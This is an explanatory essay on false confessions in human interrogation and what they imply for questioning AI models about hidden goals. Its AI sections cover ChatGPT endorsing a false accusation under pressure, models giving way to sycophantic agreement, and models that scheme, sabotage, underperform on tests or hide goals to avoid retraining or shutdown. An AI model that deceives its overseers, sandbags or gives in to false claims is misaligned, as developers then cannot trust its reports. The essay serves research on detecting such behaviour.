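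The exact ratios are uncertain. After exclusions, 296 students remained across eight groups, so the 6% represents about two people. One more false confession would have cut the highest ratio from 7.67 to less than 6. The researchers also excluded 18 students who were supposed to cheat but did not. Students who agree to help a stranger break a rule may also be more willing to sign a statement on request, so excluding those who refused may have inflated the confession rate among the guilty, although Russano and colleagues say that including the 18 did not change the pattern.

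*Studying Confessions* (2023) describes a version without a secret partner, in which 91 students had a chance to cheat and were all then accused. Of the innocent students, 17.9% confessed, close to the 20.3% that Russano and colleagues found across all their conditions.

### Asking for information instead

British police developed an alternative after a series of wrongful convictions. Three boys in London confessed in 1972 and were convicted of arson, two of them also of killing a man. The Court of Appeal later quashed the convictions. Partly in response, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act (PACE), in force from 1986, required police to record interviews, allow suspects eight hours' continuous rest in every 24, and give young or vulnerable suspects access to an independent adult. But interviewers still tried mainly to obtain confessions. That changed in the 1990s with PEACE, a training programme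 that followed the wrongful terrorism convictions of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six.

PEACE stands for the stages of an interview:

- Planning and preparation, before the interview begins.
- Engage and explain, in which the interviewer builds rapport and sets out how the interview will work.
- Account, in which the interviewer asks for a full account and tests it against the evidence.
- Closure of the interview.
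- Evaluation of what it produced.

The interviewer is supposed to keep an open mind but may keep asking rather than accept the first answer. Such methods also use evidence differently from the Reid technique. The interviewer can hold back real evidence until the suspect has given an account, then ask about any contradiction. A guilty suspect then can't prepare an explanation for that evidence, and the police don't falsely tell an innocent one that the case against him is already proven.

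Catlin and colleagues combined 29 laboratory studies to compare such information-gathering methods with accusatorial ones, including tactics from the Reid technique, and with simply asking for a confession. Their results are odds ratios, the odds of confessing under the first method divided by the odds under the second, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | True confessions | False confessions |
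|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial against information-gathering | 0.55 (0.29–1.05) | 4.41 (1.77–10.97) |
| Accusatorial against direct questioning | 1.33 (0.85–2.10) | 3.03 (1.83–5.02) |
| Information-gathering against direct questioning | 2.43 (1.29–4.59) | 0.69 (0.27–1.78) |

If 10% of innocent people confessed under information-gathering methods, an odds ratio of 4.41 would mean that about 33% confessed under accusatorial ones. Accusatorial methods also seemed to produce fewer true confessions, but the interval for that odds ratio includes 1, so there may be no real difference. These comparisons depend on only five direct tests for true confessions and seven for false ones. Catlin and colleagues also found signs that false-confession studies showing less harm from accusation had gone unpublished, which would make accusatorial methods look more harmful than they are. Still, these results don't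 suggest that investigators would lose true confessions by giving up accusatorial methods.

### Exoneration figures and the dispute over realism

Exoneration records show that people also confess falsely when the stakes are high. A newer European registry contains 136 exonerations from 20 countries, and 37% of them involved false confessions, compared with 13% in the US registry.

The US and European figures both measure the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a false confession, not how often people confess falsely. The registries leave out people who confessed falsely but were released before trial, and they probably overrepresent people who confessed, because a confession makes a conviction more likely.

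Welner and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate by the law professor Paul Cassell that about one conviction in 30,000 results from a false confession. They also give the figure as 0.006%, which is about one in 17,000. Richard Leo and Richard Ofshe replied that no one could make such an estimate, because police did not record interrogations and most false confessions go unreported.

Experiments avoid the problem of missing records but, as Welner and colleagues object, students in a staged exercise do not face anything like the pressure of a serious criminal investigation. Their review appeared in an academic journal, but the Reid firm, which has an obvious interest in this argument, hosts it on its website. The other side has an interest too, since Christian Meissner helped design the cheating experiment and co-wrote both the meta-analysis and the review by Kassin and colleagues.

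Some of the experiments support the objection. In one, police officers questioned 120 innocent men from the general public, and none confessed. However, these men counted as innocent because they had refused an invitation to cheat, so they may have been unusually hard to sway. In another, researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, and nobody confessed, even when a false witness claimed to have seen it.

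Catlin and colleagues reply that students in these experiments show physical signs of stress and do not feel free to leave. When researchers threatened legal consequences in a version of the cheating experiment, the pattern of confessions was similar. Researchers can't ethically put participants under much more pressure, and in real cases they seldom know who is guilty. Russano and colleagues accept that fewer people might confess in real interrogations but expect the same psychological processes to operate.

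The objection is a good reason not to apply the laboratory rates to police work, but a much weaker reason to doubt that pressure reduces the value of a confession. Suppose that without pressure only 10% of guilty suspects and 0.1% of innocent ones would confess, a likelihood ratio of 100. A tactic that multiplied every suspect's odds of confessing by five would still reduce the ratio to about 72.

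### Which of these pressures apply to an AI

Many human false confessions follow long interrogations, in which people confess so that they can sleep or leave. A language model needs neither sleep nor release, so this pressure is no reason to distrust its admissions. A long conversation could still affect its answers, because the model produces each one from text that includes the earlier accusations.

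Training that rewards agreement is a more serious concern. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. It might then accept an accusation as readily as it accepts a mistaken correction, without considering the consequences. The students in the cheating experiment could gain from signing only if the experimenter offered them something, whereas a model trained this way could make a false admission even if its questioner offered nothing.

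A model capable of planning might also weigh confessing against the risk of punishment, as a suspect does, with retraining or shutdown as the punishment. Falsely telling it that researchers have found a hidden goal in its internal states would be a false-evidence ploy. Assuring it that its training is to blame for any bad goals would be minimization, and might lead it to expect leniency even if the statement is true. An aligned model could also go along with a false accusation because it expects a later investigation to clear it, a mistake that innocent suspects make.

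Redwood Research's proposal to pay models for admissions resembles the deal in the cheating experiment, but the students could get their deal by signing whether or not they had cheated. Paying only models that really are scheming would give an aligned model no reason to confess, provided it believes that the developer can tell the difference. If the model doubts this, it has much the same reason to confess falsely as the innocent students had.

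Developers can avoid some of these problems by changing how they question a model. "Did you hide your goals to avoid retraining or to gain power?" forces a choice between two guilty accounts. A researcher following PEACE would instead ask the model to describe what it did during a particular task, without revealing what is in the logs. A model that sabotaged the task could give details that match the logs, while one that was merely being agreeable would have to make them up.

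## Coming to believe a false accusation

Some innocent suspects come to believe the accusation while the police are questioning them. They are not lying when they make these internalized false confessions.

Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother beaten to death in 1973. The police questioned him for hours and told him he had failed a lie-detector test, which they said was infallible. Kassin and colleagues trace how his statements changed from "This test is giving me doubts right now" to, hours later, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Eventually he described slashing his mother's throat with a razor, as if he remembered it. A court convicted him, but he soon won his release and cleared his name.

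### From doubt to false memory

Psychologists call the doubt in Reilly's first stage memory distrust. In 1982 Gisli Gudjonsson and James MacKeith described how some suspects come to distrust their own memory so deeply that they rely on other people to tell them what they did.

Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, use a theory of how people judge their own memories to explain how someone comes to believe a false accusation. People accused of a serious act normally reason that they would remember doing it, so they treat the lack of a memory as evidence against the accusation and reject it. But if a questioner convinces them that their memory is unreliable, the lack of a memory becomes weak evidence. They then look for other evidence, and the police supply most of it during an interrogation.

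The suspect can then reason sensibly to a false conclusion. Michael Crowe was 14 when someone stabbed his sister to death. After several interrogations in which police confronted him with false evidence, he said, "I'm not sure how I did it. All I know is I did it." He had inferred his guilt without remembering anything. Prosecutors dropped the charges after investigators found the girl's blood on a local drifter's clothes.

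A suspect who tries to work out how the crime happened can develop false memories. They may picture a scene and later mistake the images for memories. Repetition makes this mistake more likely. In one experiment that Nash and Wade cite, people were more likely to remember an invented experience if they had imagined it three or five times rather than once.

Many suspects never come to fully believe the accusation, and those who do often stop believing it soon after the questioning ends. For this reason, Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo prefer the term "persuaded" false confession. But some beliefs last. In Iceland in the 1970s, police kept six suspects in solitary confinement and questioned them at length about two assumed murders. All six falsely confessed and were convicted. Five came to distrust their memories and believed they were guilty for between a month and several years. Iceland's Supreme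 Court overturned the murder convictions in 2018.

The Beatrice Six, named after the Nebraska town where the murder took place, were also innocent. Four of them confessed after police told them there was evidence against them and a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed their memories of the crime. This suggestion is particularly hard for an innocent person to resist, because it implies that a guilty person wouldn't remember the crime either. DNA cleared the six 20 years later, yet two of them still had vivid "memories" of the killing.

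It is hard to know from case histories what a suspect believed. Someone who gave in to pressure might later find it less embarrassing to say that the police had convinced them. That explanation doesn't fit the two Beatrice defendants well, because they claimed to remember a murder after DNA had cleared them, when they had nothing to gain by saying so.

### The forbidden key

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, tested whether false evidence could make innocent people sign a confession, believe it and invent details to support it. They told 75 students that the study was a reaction-time test. Each student typed letters read aloud by another student, who was secretly working for the researchers. The experimenter warned them not to press the ALT key because doing so would crash the computer and destroy the data. After about a minute the computer crashed,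 as the researchers had arranged, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. None of the students had pressed it, and all denied it at first.

The researchers had some students type at 43 letters a minute and others at 67. The faster pace caused more errors and presumably left students less sure which keys they had pressed. The person reading the letters either claimed to have seen the student press the key or said she had not seen what happened.

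The experimenter then asked each student to sign a confession. To find out whether the students believed what it said, a second accomplice, posing as the next participant, asked them outside the room what had happened. Some replied without hedging that they had hit the wrong key. Finally, the experimenter asked the students to reconstruct the accident, and some described how or when they had pressed the key.

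| Typing speed | Witness | Signed | Believed it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Saw nothing | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast | Saw nothing | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow | Claimed to see it | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast | Claimed to see it | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| All students | | 69% | 28% | 9% |

A signature was poor evidence of belief. About a third of the slow typists signed even without a false witness, and none of them believed what they had signed. Among the fast typists, the witness raised the share who believed it from 12% to 65%. Each group had fewer than about 20 students, so the 6% is a single person.

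Three later studies repeated the typing test with variations, and between 61% and 82% of participants took responsibility for the crash. But anyone might hit the wrong key by accident without noticing. In *False Confessions and the Use of Incriminating Evidence*, Cole, Teboul and colleagues (2013) argue that uncertainty about what happened matters more than the false evidence, and point out that about half the students signed the confession without a false witness.

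To test their argument, Cole and colleagues ran the experiment in which none of 55 students confessed to breaking a lamp. The lamp was already broken when each student sat down to fill in a questionnaire. A secretary told 26 of them that she had heard it break while they were in the room. This troubled them, but they had seen the broken lamp when they arrived and knew they were innocent.

Three of the five researchers worked for a firm that trains interrogators, so they had an interest in defending the use of false evidence. Their explanation is still good, but the experiment shows only that a short accusation fails when the memory is clear and recent. Reilly gave in after hours of questioning, and Cole and colleagues accept that longer questioning might have produced at least one confession.

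Nash and Wade used stronger false evidence. They filmed 30 students at the University of Warwick playing a quiz in which players took fake money from a "bank" after a right answer and returned it after a wrong one. They then edited the film, replacing a green tick on the screen with a red cross, so that the student seemed to take money after a wrong answer. Two or three hours later, they accused the students of doing this. Half the students watched the film and half were only told that it existed. All 30 signed a confession, although it meant giving up their £6 fee. If they had refused, they would only have had to meet the professor, who might still have paid them.

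In a second experiment, with 30 new students, the researchers made the accusation less plausible by saying the student had taken money three times. Even so, 28 signed. Of the 15 who watched the film, 11 spoke as if they fully believed they had taken the money, compared with 2 of the 15 who only heard about it. Only two of the 30 invented details. No group faced the accusation without any mention of a film, so the results don't show how many students would have confessed anyway.

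When asked whether they remembered taking the money, one student said no, but added that the video was "kind of quite clear". Nash and Wade counted this as full belief. Like Crowe's, the student's belief about the past rested entirely on someone else's evidence.

### How many people remember a crime they did not commit

A dispute about a much more dramatic experiment centres on whether such a belief counts as a memory. In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) tried to persuade young adults that as teenagers they had committed a crime (theft, assault or assault with a weapon) that led to contact with the police. They asked the participants' parents or other carers about real events, then interviewed each participant three times about a real event and an invented one. The interviewers presented the invented event as fact and encouraged participants to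 imagine the scene. Shaw and Porter classified 21 of the 30 participants (70%) as having a false memory of a crime by the end. Shaw said in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Can Be Convinced They Committed a Crime That Never Happened* that three hours of friendly conversation were enough to produce one.

That was far above the usual figure. A 2017 analysis by Alan Scoboria and others pooled 423 reports from eight studies that tried to plant memories of childhood events. About 30% of the reports counted as false memories of some kind, and 22% as "full" or "robust" ones.

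Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017), in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, suspected that the difference came from how Shaw and Porter defined a false memory. Shaw and Porter required a participant to give at least ten details, and to say afterwards that they had believed the event happened and that they had forgotten it. A participant could meet these conditions by accepting the story and guessing at the details. In an example from The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describing a classmate in a red T-shirt who lived nearby would have counted as six details.

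Wade and colleagues had two trained judges, who did not know what the researchers expected to find, reclassify the same transcripts. Using Shaw and Porter's rules, the judges reproduced the 70% exactly. They then applied two other sets of rules that separate people who seem to remember an event from people who merely accept that it happened or picture it. Under one set, 30% had false memories and 43% had false beliefs. Under the other, the figures were 26% and 43%. Each pair adds up to roughly the original 70%.

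Shaw and Porter had avoided the rules already established in 2015 because they feared that these might not distinguish meaningfully between participants and inflate the number of false memories. Wade and colleagues also asked more than 300 members of the public to read some of the transcripts, since a definition isn't correct merely because other researchers use it. Shaw and Porter had classed all of these transcripts as memories. The readers rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the person was remembering. The average rating was 66 in one experiment and 52 in the other when the judges had also found a memory, compared with 17 and 22 when the judges had found only a belief.

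The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how many people remembered the crime, and it is still more than a quarter. But a person can confess without a memory, as Crowe did, and many of the participants who only believed the story might have signed a statement if a police officer had asked. The higher figure is closer to the proportion at risk of confessing, although nobody in the experiment faced punishment.

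### Heaton's interrogation of ChatGPT

In 2026 Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, spent a weekend trying to get a false confession from OpenAI's ChatGPT using tactics from the Reid technique. According to The Intercept, he accused it of hacking into his email and sending text messages to his contacts, which it had no means of doing.

ChatGPT denied it. Heaton told it that things would go better if it admitted what it had done, and then threatened it. Neither worked. Amanda Knox, whom Italian courts convicted of murder and later cleared, reports in The Free Press that ChatGPT answered at one point, "I won't produce a false confession."

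Heaton then lied about the evidence. He looked up the name of a real OpenAI employee and told ChatGPT that this person had found an architectural flaw that let the chatbot break into his email. By his account, ChatGPT still treated the accusation as impossible but indicated that it could not prove his claims wrong. He offered to draft a confession and eventually found wording that it would endorse.

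The statement begins by reporting that OpenAI's investigation had blamed "an OpenAI system associated with this ChatGPT session" for the messages. It continues, "I accept this conclusion," and offers to help the technical team prevent a recurrence.

Saul Kassin, a co-author of both the review of confessions and the ALT-key experiment, told The Intercept that ChatGPT lacks human weaknesses such as stress and fatigue. "If ChatGPT can be induced into a false confession, then who isn't vulnerable?" he asked. Long questioning can exhaust a human suspect. Knox says that Italian police questioned her for 53 hours over five days in a language she barely spoke. But Kassin's argument works only if a chatbot is otherwise at least as hard to mislead as a person, and it may be much easier to mislead. The students accused of breaking the lamp could remember seeing it already broken, but ChatGPT had no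 comparable memory with which to answer a claim about a hidden flaw.

It is also doubtful that ChatGPT confessed. In the statement, it accepts what a supposed investigation found about a system "associated with" the session, but never says "I sent the messages." If a bank told a customer that a software fault had sent payments from her account, and she replied that she accepted its conclusion, few people would say she had confessed to fraud.

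Like Crowe, ChatGPT accepted a falsehood it was told. It first correctly denied the accusation, then endorsed it because a user claimed to have heard it from an employee. This is a real failure, and it would matter if a developer were asking about sabotage. Since Crowe's statement is generally considered a false confession, a defender of Heaton could argue, with some justification, that ChatGPT's is one too. But Crowe said in his own words that he had done it, whereas Heaton wrote ChatGPT's statement and apparently had to adjust it before ChatGPT would accept it.

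The experiment was also a single informal trial. Because the bargaining and threats came first, it can't show whether the lie would have worked without them. Heaton made only one accusation, and other accusations known to be false would have shown how readily ChatGPT accepted blame in general. He could also have tested a harmless false claim, such as an employee's supposed finding about the location of ChatGPT's servers. If ChatGPT had accepted that just as easily, the result would reflect trust in OpenAI and have little to do with guilt.

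The Intercept does not name the version of ChatGPT, and versions may differ. It discloses that it is suing OpenAI and that the article's author holds a fellowship at Heaton's centre. Both are reasons to want an independent repetition before drawing conclusions about chatbots in general, though neither makes the account wrong.

### Agreement, inference and belief in a model

When a model writes "I accept this conclusion", it may just be agreeing with the user. A researcher could check by keeping the evidence the same and changing what the user seems to want. For example, the user could report the employee's finding but say he hopes it is mistaken. If the model then rejects the finding, its answer probably depends on the user's wishes.

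The model may instead be drawing an inference from the evidence in the conversation. If so, its answer should change when the evidence does, such as when the user says that the employee has withdrawn the finding or that the finding came from an anonymous stranger. Heaton's account suggests some inference, because pressure alone failed and a claim about evidence succeeded. But ChatGPT might have endorsed the final wording mainly because the drafting had made it mild, so this is less clear.

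If a model believed a false accusation, the belief would affect more than its answer to the accusation. Kassin and Kiechel tested for belief by having someone other than the accuser ask what had happened. A researcher could similarly ask the model, later in the same conversation, to list the urgent security problems with the user's accounts. If the list included the model's access to the user's email, the model would be treating the accusation as fact when nobody was asking it to confess. Whether this counts as belief depends partly on the definition, as did whether Shaw and Porter's participants had formed false memories.

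Such a belief would normally disappear when the conversation ends. A new session starts without the earlier text, unless the product saves notes between sessions or the developer trains the model on the transcript. The two Beatrice defendants, by contrast, kept their false memories after the questioning ended.

This lack of memory also makes it hard for a model to deny a claim about an earlier session. Suppose that a person accused of sending some messages thinks it equally likely that they did and did not, but would remember sending them 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, having no memory of it changes the odds of guilt as follows:

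1 × (5% / 100%) = 1 to 20

The probability falls from 50% to about 5%. A model that keeps nothing from earlier sessions will have no memory of sending the messages whether it sent them or not, so the likelihood ratio is 100% / 100%, or 1, and the probability stays at 50%.

Memory distrust is usually a mistake in a person, because most people would remember committing a murder, but it is accurate for a model asked about last month. The model can still cite general facts, such as having no access to the user's email. However, much of a model's information about itself comes from training data written before its release, so it can't easily rule out a flaw that someone claims to have discovered since. It can more easily check an accusation about the current session, because the text it can read would normally include any messages it had sent. Heaton's final wording avoided this check by blaming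 a system "associated with" the session, which could have acted without leaving anything in the conversation.

A model doesn't have to accept an accusation about an event it has no record of. The most accurate answer would be that it has no such record, that the claim seems unlikely given what it can normally do, and that the developer's logs could show whether the event happened. If the model admits to the act instead, the admission adds no evidence beyond what the questioner supplied.

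## Measuring how easily someone yields to suggestion

The same interrogation can lead one innocent person to confess but not another. Courts sometimes ask psychologists whether a defendant is the sort of person who would confess falsely. Gisli Gudjonsson, who helped identify memory distrust, devised two tests to help psychologists answer.

### The two Gudjonsson scales

The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures how readily someone accepts as true what a question implies. *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The tester presents a short story and asks the person to recall as much of it as possible. The tester then asks 20 questions, 15 of which are misleading. If the story contains no dog, for example, the tester might ask what colour the dog was. After the person has answered, the tester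 says that some of the answers were wrong and repeats the questions.

Yield is the number of misleading questions the person went along with in the first round, up to 15. Shift is the number of answers the person changed in the second round, up to 20. The Total is the sum of the two, up to 35.

Suppose a woman goes along with 6 of the 15 misleading questions and, after hearing that she made mistakes, changes 5 of her 20 answers. Her Yield is 6, her Shift is 5 and her Total is 11. Shift counts changes in either direction, so she would get the same score for correcting five errors as for making five new ones.

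The Gudjonsson Compliance Scale measures the tendency to go along with other people without believing them. The person marks 20 statements, such as "I give in easily to people when I am pressured", true or false, and the score is the number of compliant answers. A defendant who wants a court to reject a confession can easily see which answers would help. The suggestibility test looks like a memory test, so its purpose is less obvious. But it doesn't completely separate suggestibility from compliance, because someone who names a colour for the dog may believe in the dog or may just want to be helpful.

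### How well the scores pick out false confessors

Otgaar and colleagues pooled studies that compared the scores of people who had confessed falsely, or said they had, with other people's scores. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column below converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen false confessor scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other group, which would be 50% if the test did not distinguish the groups at all. The conversion assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

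| Setting | Scale | Cohen's d (95% interval) | Chance that the false confessor scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Suggestibility | 0.33 (0.10 to 0.55) | 59% |
| Laboratory | Compliance | 0.12 (−0.18 to 0.43) | 53% |
| Field | Suggestibility | 1.09 (0.75 to 1.43) | 78% |
| Field | Compliance | 1.28 (0.90 to 1.66) | 82% |

The laboratory studies all used versions of the computer-crash experiment, so the researchers knew that everyone was innocent. There were only a handful of studies, mostly small, and they mainly tested students, who may differ too little in suggestibility for a strong link to show. Only two studies measured whether people came to believe their confession, and they found no connection with suggestibility (d = 0.00), although that is where suggestibility ought to matter most.

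The field results are stronger but harder to trust. Nobody knew whether the suspects and prisoners who claimed to have confessed falsely were telling the truth. The results also depend heavily on the comparison group. In one study, 76 alleged false confessors differed on suggestibility by 0.67 from other offenders in psychiatric care and by 1.42 from suspects who had resisted police questioning. People chosen because they resisted questioning will naturally do well on a test of resisting it. In a broader sample of Icelandic prisoners, those who reported a false confession had an average Total score of 9.0, slightly below the others' 9.4.

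At least one of the review's figures also looks wrong. The review reports a d of 0.68 for a comparison of 100 alleged false confessors with 104 other people referred for forensic assessment, but the averages and standard deviations it prints give a d of about 0.47.

The abstract says the evidence "unequivocally" links high suggestibility to false confession, but the discussion says the experimental results should be treated with "the utmost care". The discussion is fairer. A link with suggestibility probably exists, but the laboratory figure is far too weak to settle an individual case. Rassin and Israëls (2014), in *False Confessions in the Lab*, point out that innocent, well-educated people also confess in experiments, so the situation can produce a false confession even when the suspect isn't unusually suggestible.

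A low score can mislead a court too. In 1991 a psychological assessment found Oliver Campbell "not suggestible" on the Gudjonsson scale, although he had confessed to the police. According to The Justice Gap, he gave in during an interview with no solicitor present, only his foster mother, whom he loved and feared disappointing. The scale's questions about a story could hardly reproduce the pressure he felt from her. He served more than 11 years in prison before the Court of Appeal overturned his conviction.

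Suggestibility may also be the wrong trait to measure. A Dutch mother known as Kim V. confessed to stabbing her two small children, then said she had confessed only so that she would be allowed to attend their cremation. The experts in her case disagreed about whether her suggestibility was relevant. If her explanation was true, her suggestibility probably wasn't relevant, because she never believed the accusation and gave in to get something she wanted.

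### The MacKenzie case

A more direct test is to accuse the suspect of something that never happened. David MacKenzie, a patient at Rampton high-security hospital in England, had confessed to killing two elderly London women, Barbara Pinder and Henrietta Osbourne, and to 12 other killings that the prosecution did not believe he could have committed. A defence specialist then made up a killing, and MacKenzie confessed to that too, according to the case summary *Regina v MacKenzie*.

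The Independent's *Law report* explains that the trial judge let the jury hear his confessions to the two London killings because the police had put no pressure on him. The jury convicted him of manslaughter in 1990. The prosecution argued that he knew facts only the killer could have known, but the press had covered both killings heavily. The Independent's *Court sets out tighter rules on confessions evidence* reports that he had also left out striking details, including the pen and knitting needle that the killer left in the bodies.

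The Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter convictions in 1992. It ruled that a judge must stop a case that depends wholly on unconvincing confessions by a defendant with a significant mental handicap. MacKenzie's reasons for confessing remain unclear. Medical witnesses said he was determined to stay at Rampton and might say whatever would keep him there. The appeal judges also heard that he had bizarre feelings of guilt.

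The invented killing was a control accusation, one the questioner knows is false. MacKenzie's answer proved that he could confess to a killing he had not committed, but not that he was innocent of the other two. A guilty man can also be a compulsive confessor, so a court would have to rely on the other evidence. In the London killings, no other evidence pointed to MacKenzie. He had also confessed to two arsons, for which there was independent evidence, and the court upheld those convictions.

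One control accusation is also a poor measure of how often someone confesses falsely. A man who admits to only one in 20 invented crimes still has a 5% chance of admitting to the first one he hears. MacKenzie's dozen other confessions made it very unlikely that he rarely confessed falsely and had admitted to the invented crime by chance. A control accusation can also differ from the real one in ways that matter. For example, a patient may tell a psychologist things he would not tell a detective.

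### Control accusations against language models

*Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors by Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a similar test. The researchers asked three models about four traits that nobody had trained into them, with 40 questions for each trait. The table shows how many times each model admitted to the trait.

| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
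|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing academic citations | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Dodging requests that could increase animal suffering | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Giving uncritical praise to researchers from Anthropic | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Promoting itself over other models | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| All four (160 questions) | 31 (19%) | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (2.5%) |

Llama admitted to inventing citations as often as it admitted to flattering Anthropic's researchers. It might really invent citations, but it has no obvious reason to flatter those researchers, which suggests that most of its admissions did not describe real faults.

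Cooney and his colleagues also put 22 yes/no questions to Llama and to a model organism, a version that other researchers had deliberately given a flaw, in this case a hidden objective of exploiting biases in the system that scores its answers. For 11 of the questions, "yes" would have been a true admission from the flawed model and a false one from the ordinary model. The flawed model answered yes to 3 of them and the ordinary model to 4, so an admission on these questions was no evidence of the flaw, though the numbers are small.

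Both models answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?" Llama's answer apparently depended on the adjective. On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, Llama 3.3 70B made three false admissions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B made six, but Google's Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made none.

A detailed admission may be no better evidence than a bare yes. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models with different trained quirks, asked about them in three ways, and found that confession rates varied greatly with both the quirk and the question. A control model that had learned from a teacher without a quirk still confessed, in specific and sinister-sounding terms, to maximising user engagement and collecting data, and the details depended largely on the question.

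Wording can also prevent true admissions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models reported about their own harmful behaviour with what they actually did. When asked directly, the models gave answers that barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04, where 1 is perfect) and tended to understate it. Asking them to compare two situations raised the correlation to 0.22, which is still weak. A developer who chooses a wording because it rarely produces false admissions may therefore miss many true ones.

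### How much the wording of pressure matters

The second round of the Gudjonsson test also has a counterpart in language models. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that a model will often change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", although the question contains no new evidence. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much the wording of such pressure matters. Both used ordinary questions and did not ask models to admit to anything.

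Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took factual questions that small models had answered correctly in two different wordings and pressed each model to accept a particular wrong answer. Two of the researchers each wrote six versions of the challenge before seeing any responses, and the team compared these with a standard script. On average, the models accepted the wrong answer less often with the new versions, by 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for a DeepSeek model. For the Qwen model, individual versions ranged from 22 points below the standard script to 8 points above it. Each result is based on only 23 to 37 questions.

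Spreading the pressure over several messages instead of putting it all in the last one raised Qwen's acceptance of wrong answers by 27 points. It had no clear effect on the other two models.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* that the wording of a suggestion made almost no difference to how often models endorsed it. They tested eight larger models on 200 items, pushing a chosen answer three times in each conversation. Some pushes only repeated the answer, while others began with a logical fallacy or an emotional appeal. By the end, the models endorsed the pushed answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals.

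These results are compatible. Yang and colleagues kept the wording of the demand the same and changed only what came before it, whereas Dutta and colleagues rewrote the whole challenge and used much smaller models. Adding an emotional appeal to a demand may therefore have little effect, even if rephrasing the demand has a large one.

The subject of the question mattered far more in the larger study. Models gave up easily checked facts in 1.3% of conversations but endorsed a user's personal choice in 77%. On hard logic puzzles, they accepted the wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they could not. An accusation about a hidden goal is probably more like a puzzle the model can't reliably solve, because the model has little ability to check it. Training can counter this tendency, however. On contested political questions, one model endorsed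 the user's position in 0.4% of conversations and another in 51.4%.

### What a baseline has to specify

To interpret a model's admission, a developer needs to know how often a model without the flaw would make the same admission. This baseline has to come from the same model or a close equivalent, with the same settings. Yang and colleagues found that two models completely stopped accepting wrong answers to puzzles and equations when allowed to reason at length, so a rate measured with reasoning off may not apply when it is on. The wording of the question and the messages before it also have to match.

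The control accusation also needs to be about as believable as the real one. Llama denied having a secret objective to maximise paperclips, a stock example of a dangerous AI goal, but admitted to having a hidden objective. A developer who used only the paperclip question as a control would have wrongly concluded that Llama does not make false admissions.

The baseline has to come from questions whose true answers are known, which rules out asking the suspect model the real question. The developer can instead put that question to a version of the model known to lack the flaw, but the training that created the flaw may also have changed how readily the model admits things. In the 22-question test, for example, the flawed model falsely claimed a secret objective to take over the world, while the ordinary one denied having it. The developer can also ask the suspect model about flaws it is known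 not to have, which keeps the model the same but changes the accusation. Using both methods would help, since they have different weaknesses.

The baseline also needs enough questions. A model that makes false admissions 7% of the time has about a 5% chance of making none in 40 independent questions. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 questions. If, as before, 5% of models are misaligned and 60% of those admit it, a model that admits to being misaligned is 31% likely to be misaligned when the false-admission rate is 7%, and 76% likely when the rate is 1%.

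## Informants and intelligence sources who are paid for what they say

In a secondary confession, a third party, such as a cellmate, tells the police that they heard a suspect admit the crime. People who report such confessions usually want something in return, often a shorter sentence. Intelligence services have a similar problem with sources who want money or asylum. AI developers could soon have it too, because some researchers want to pay models for admissions and for reports about other models.

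### How an informant invents a confession

To make an invented confession believable, an informant has to know something about the crime and show that he could have spoken to the suspect. The Los Angeles Times' *Jailhouse Snitches* (1989) describes how inmates of Los Angeles County's jails did this. Some kept files of newspaper cuttings or stole legal papers from other prisoners' cells. Others pretended to be amateur lawyers offering free advice, or traded cigarettes for details from fellow informants. The conversation itself was easy to invent. An informant could ask a man why he was in jail, listen to him insist that he was innocent, and then report that he had confessed.

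Israel Issacs gave three versions of his story accusing Jose Calderin of murder. He first said that he had seen Calderin commit the murder outside a bar. A lawyer who represented both men pointed out that Issacs had been in jail at the time. Issacs then said that Calderin had confessed to him in jail, but Calderin had gone to jail only after Issacs accused him. Finally, Issacs said he had heard the confession over the telephone, and prosecutors had him testify to that. Calderin spent ten weeks in jail before they dropped the charges. Issacs got early release for helping with other investigations, although the prosecutor who arranged it rated his credibility at zero out of ten.

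Sometimes several informants worked on the same suspect. According to one inmate, the informants on one cell row knew all about Terry Craig, a murder suspect, before he moved in. One of them gave detectives a handwritten confession, supposedly from Craig, that another had allegedly forged. The prosecutor decided that Craig had not written it and used none of the three informants who had come forward.

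### Leslie Vernon White's demonstration

When an informant reported a confession, the authorities in Los Angeles traditionally checked whether he knew facts that only the criminal should have known and whether he and the suspect had ever been in jail together. In October 1988 Leslie Vernon White, a convicted kidnapper and longtime informant, showed sheriff's deputies that he could fake both kinds of evidence.

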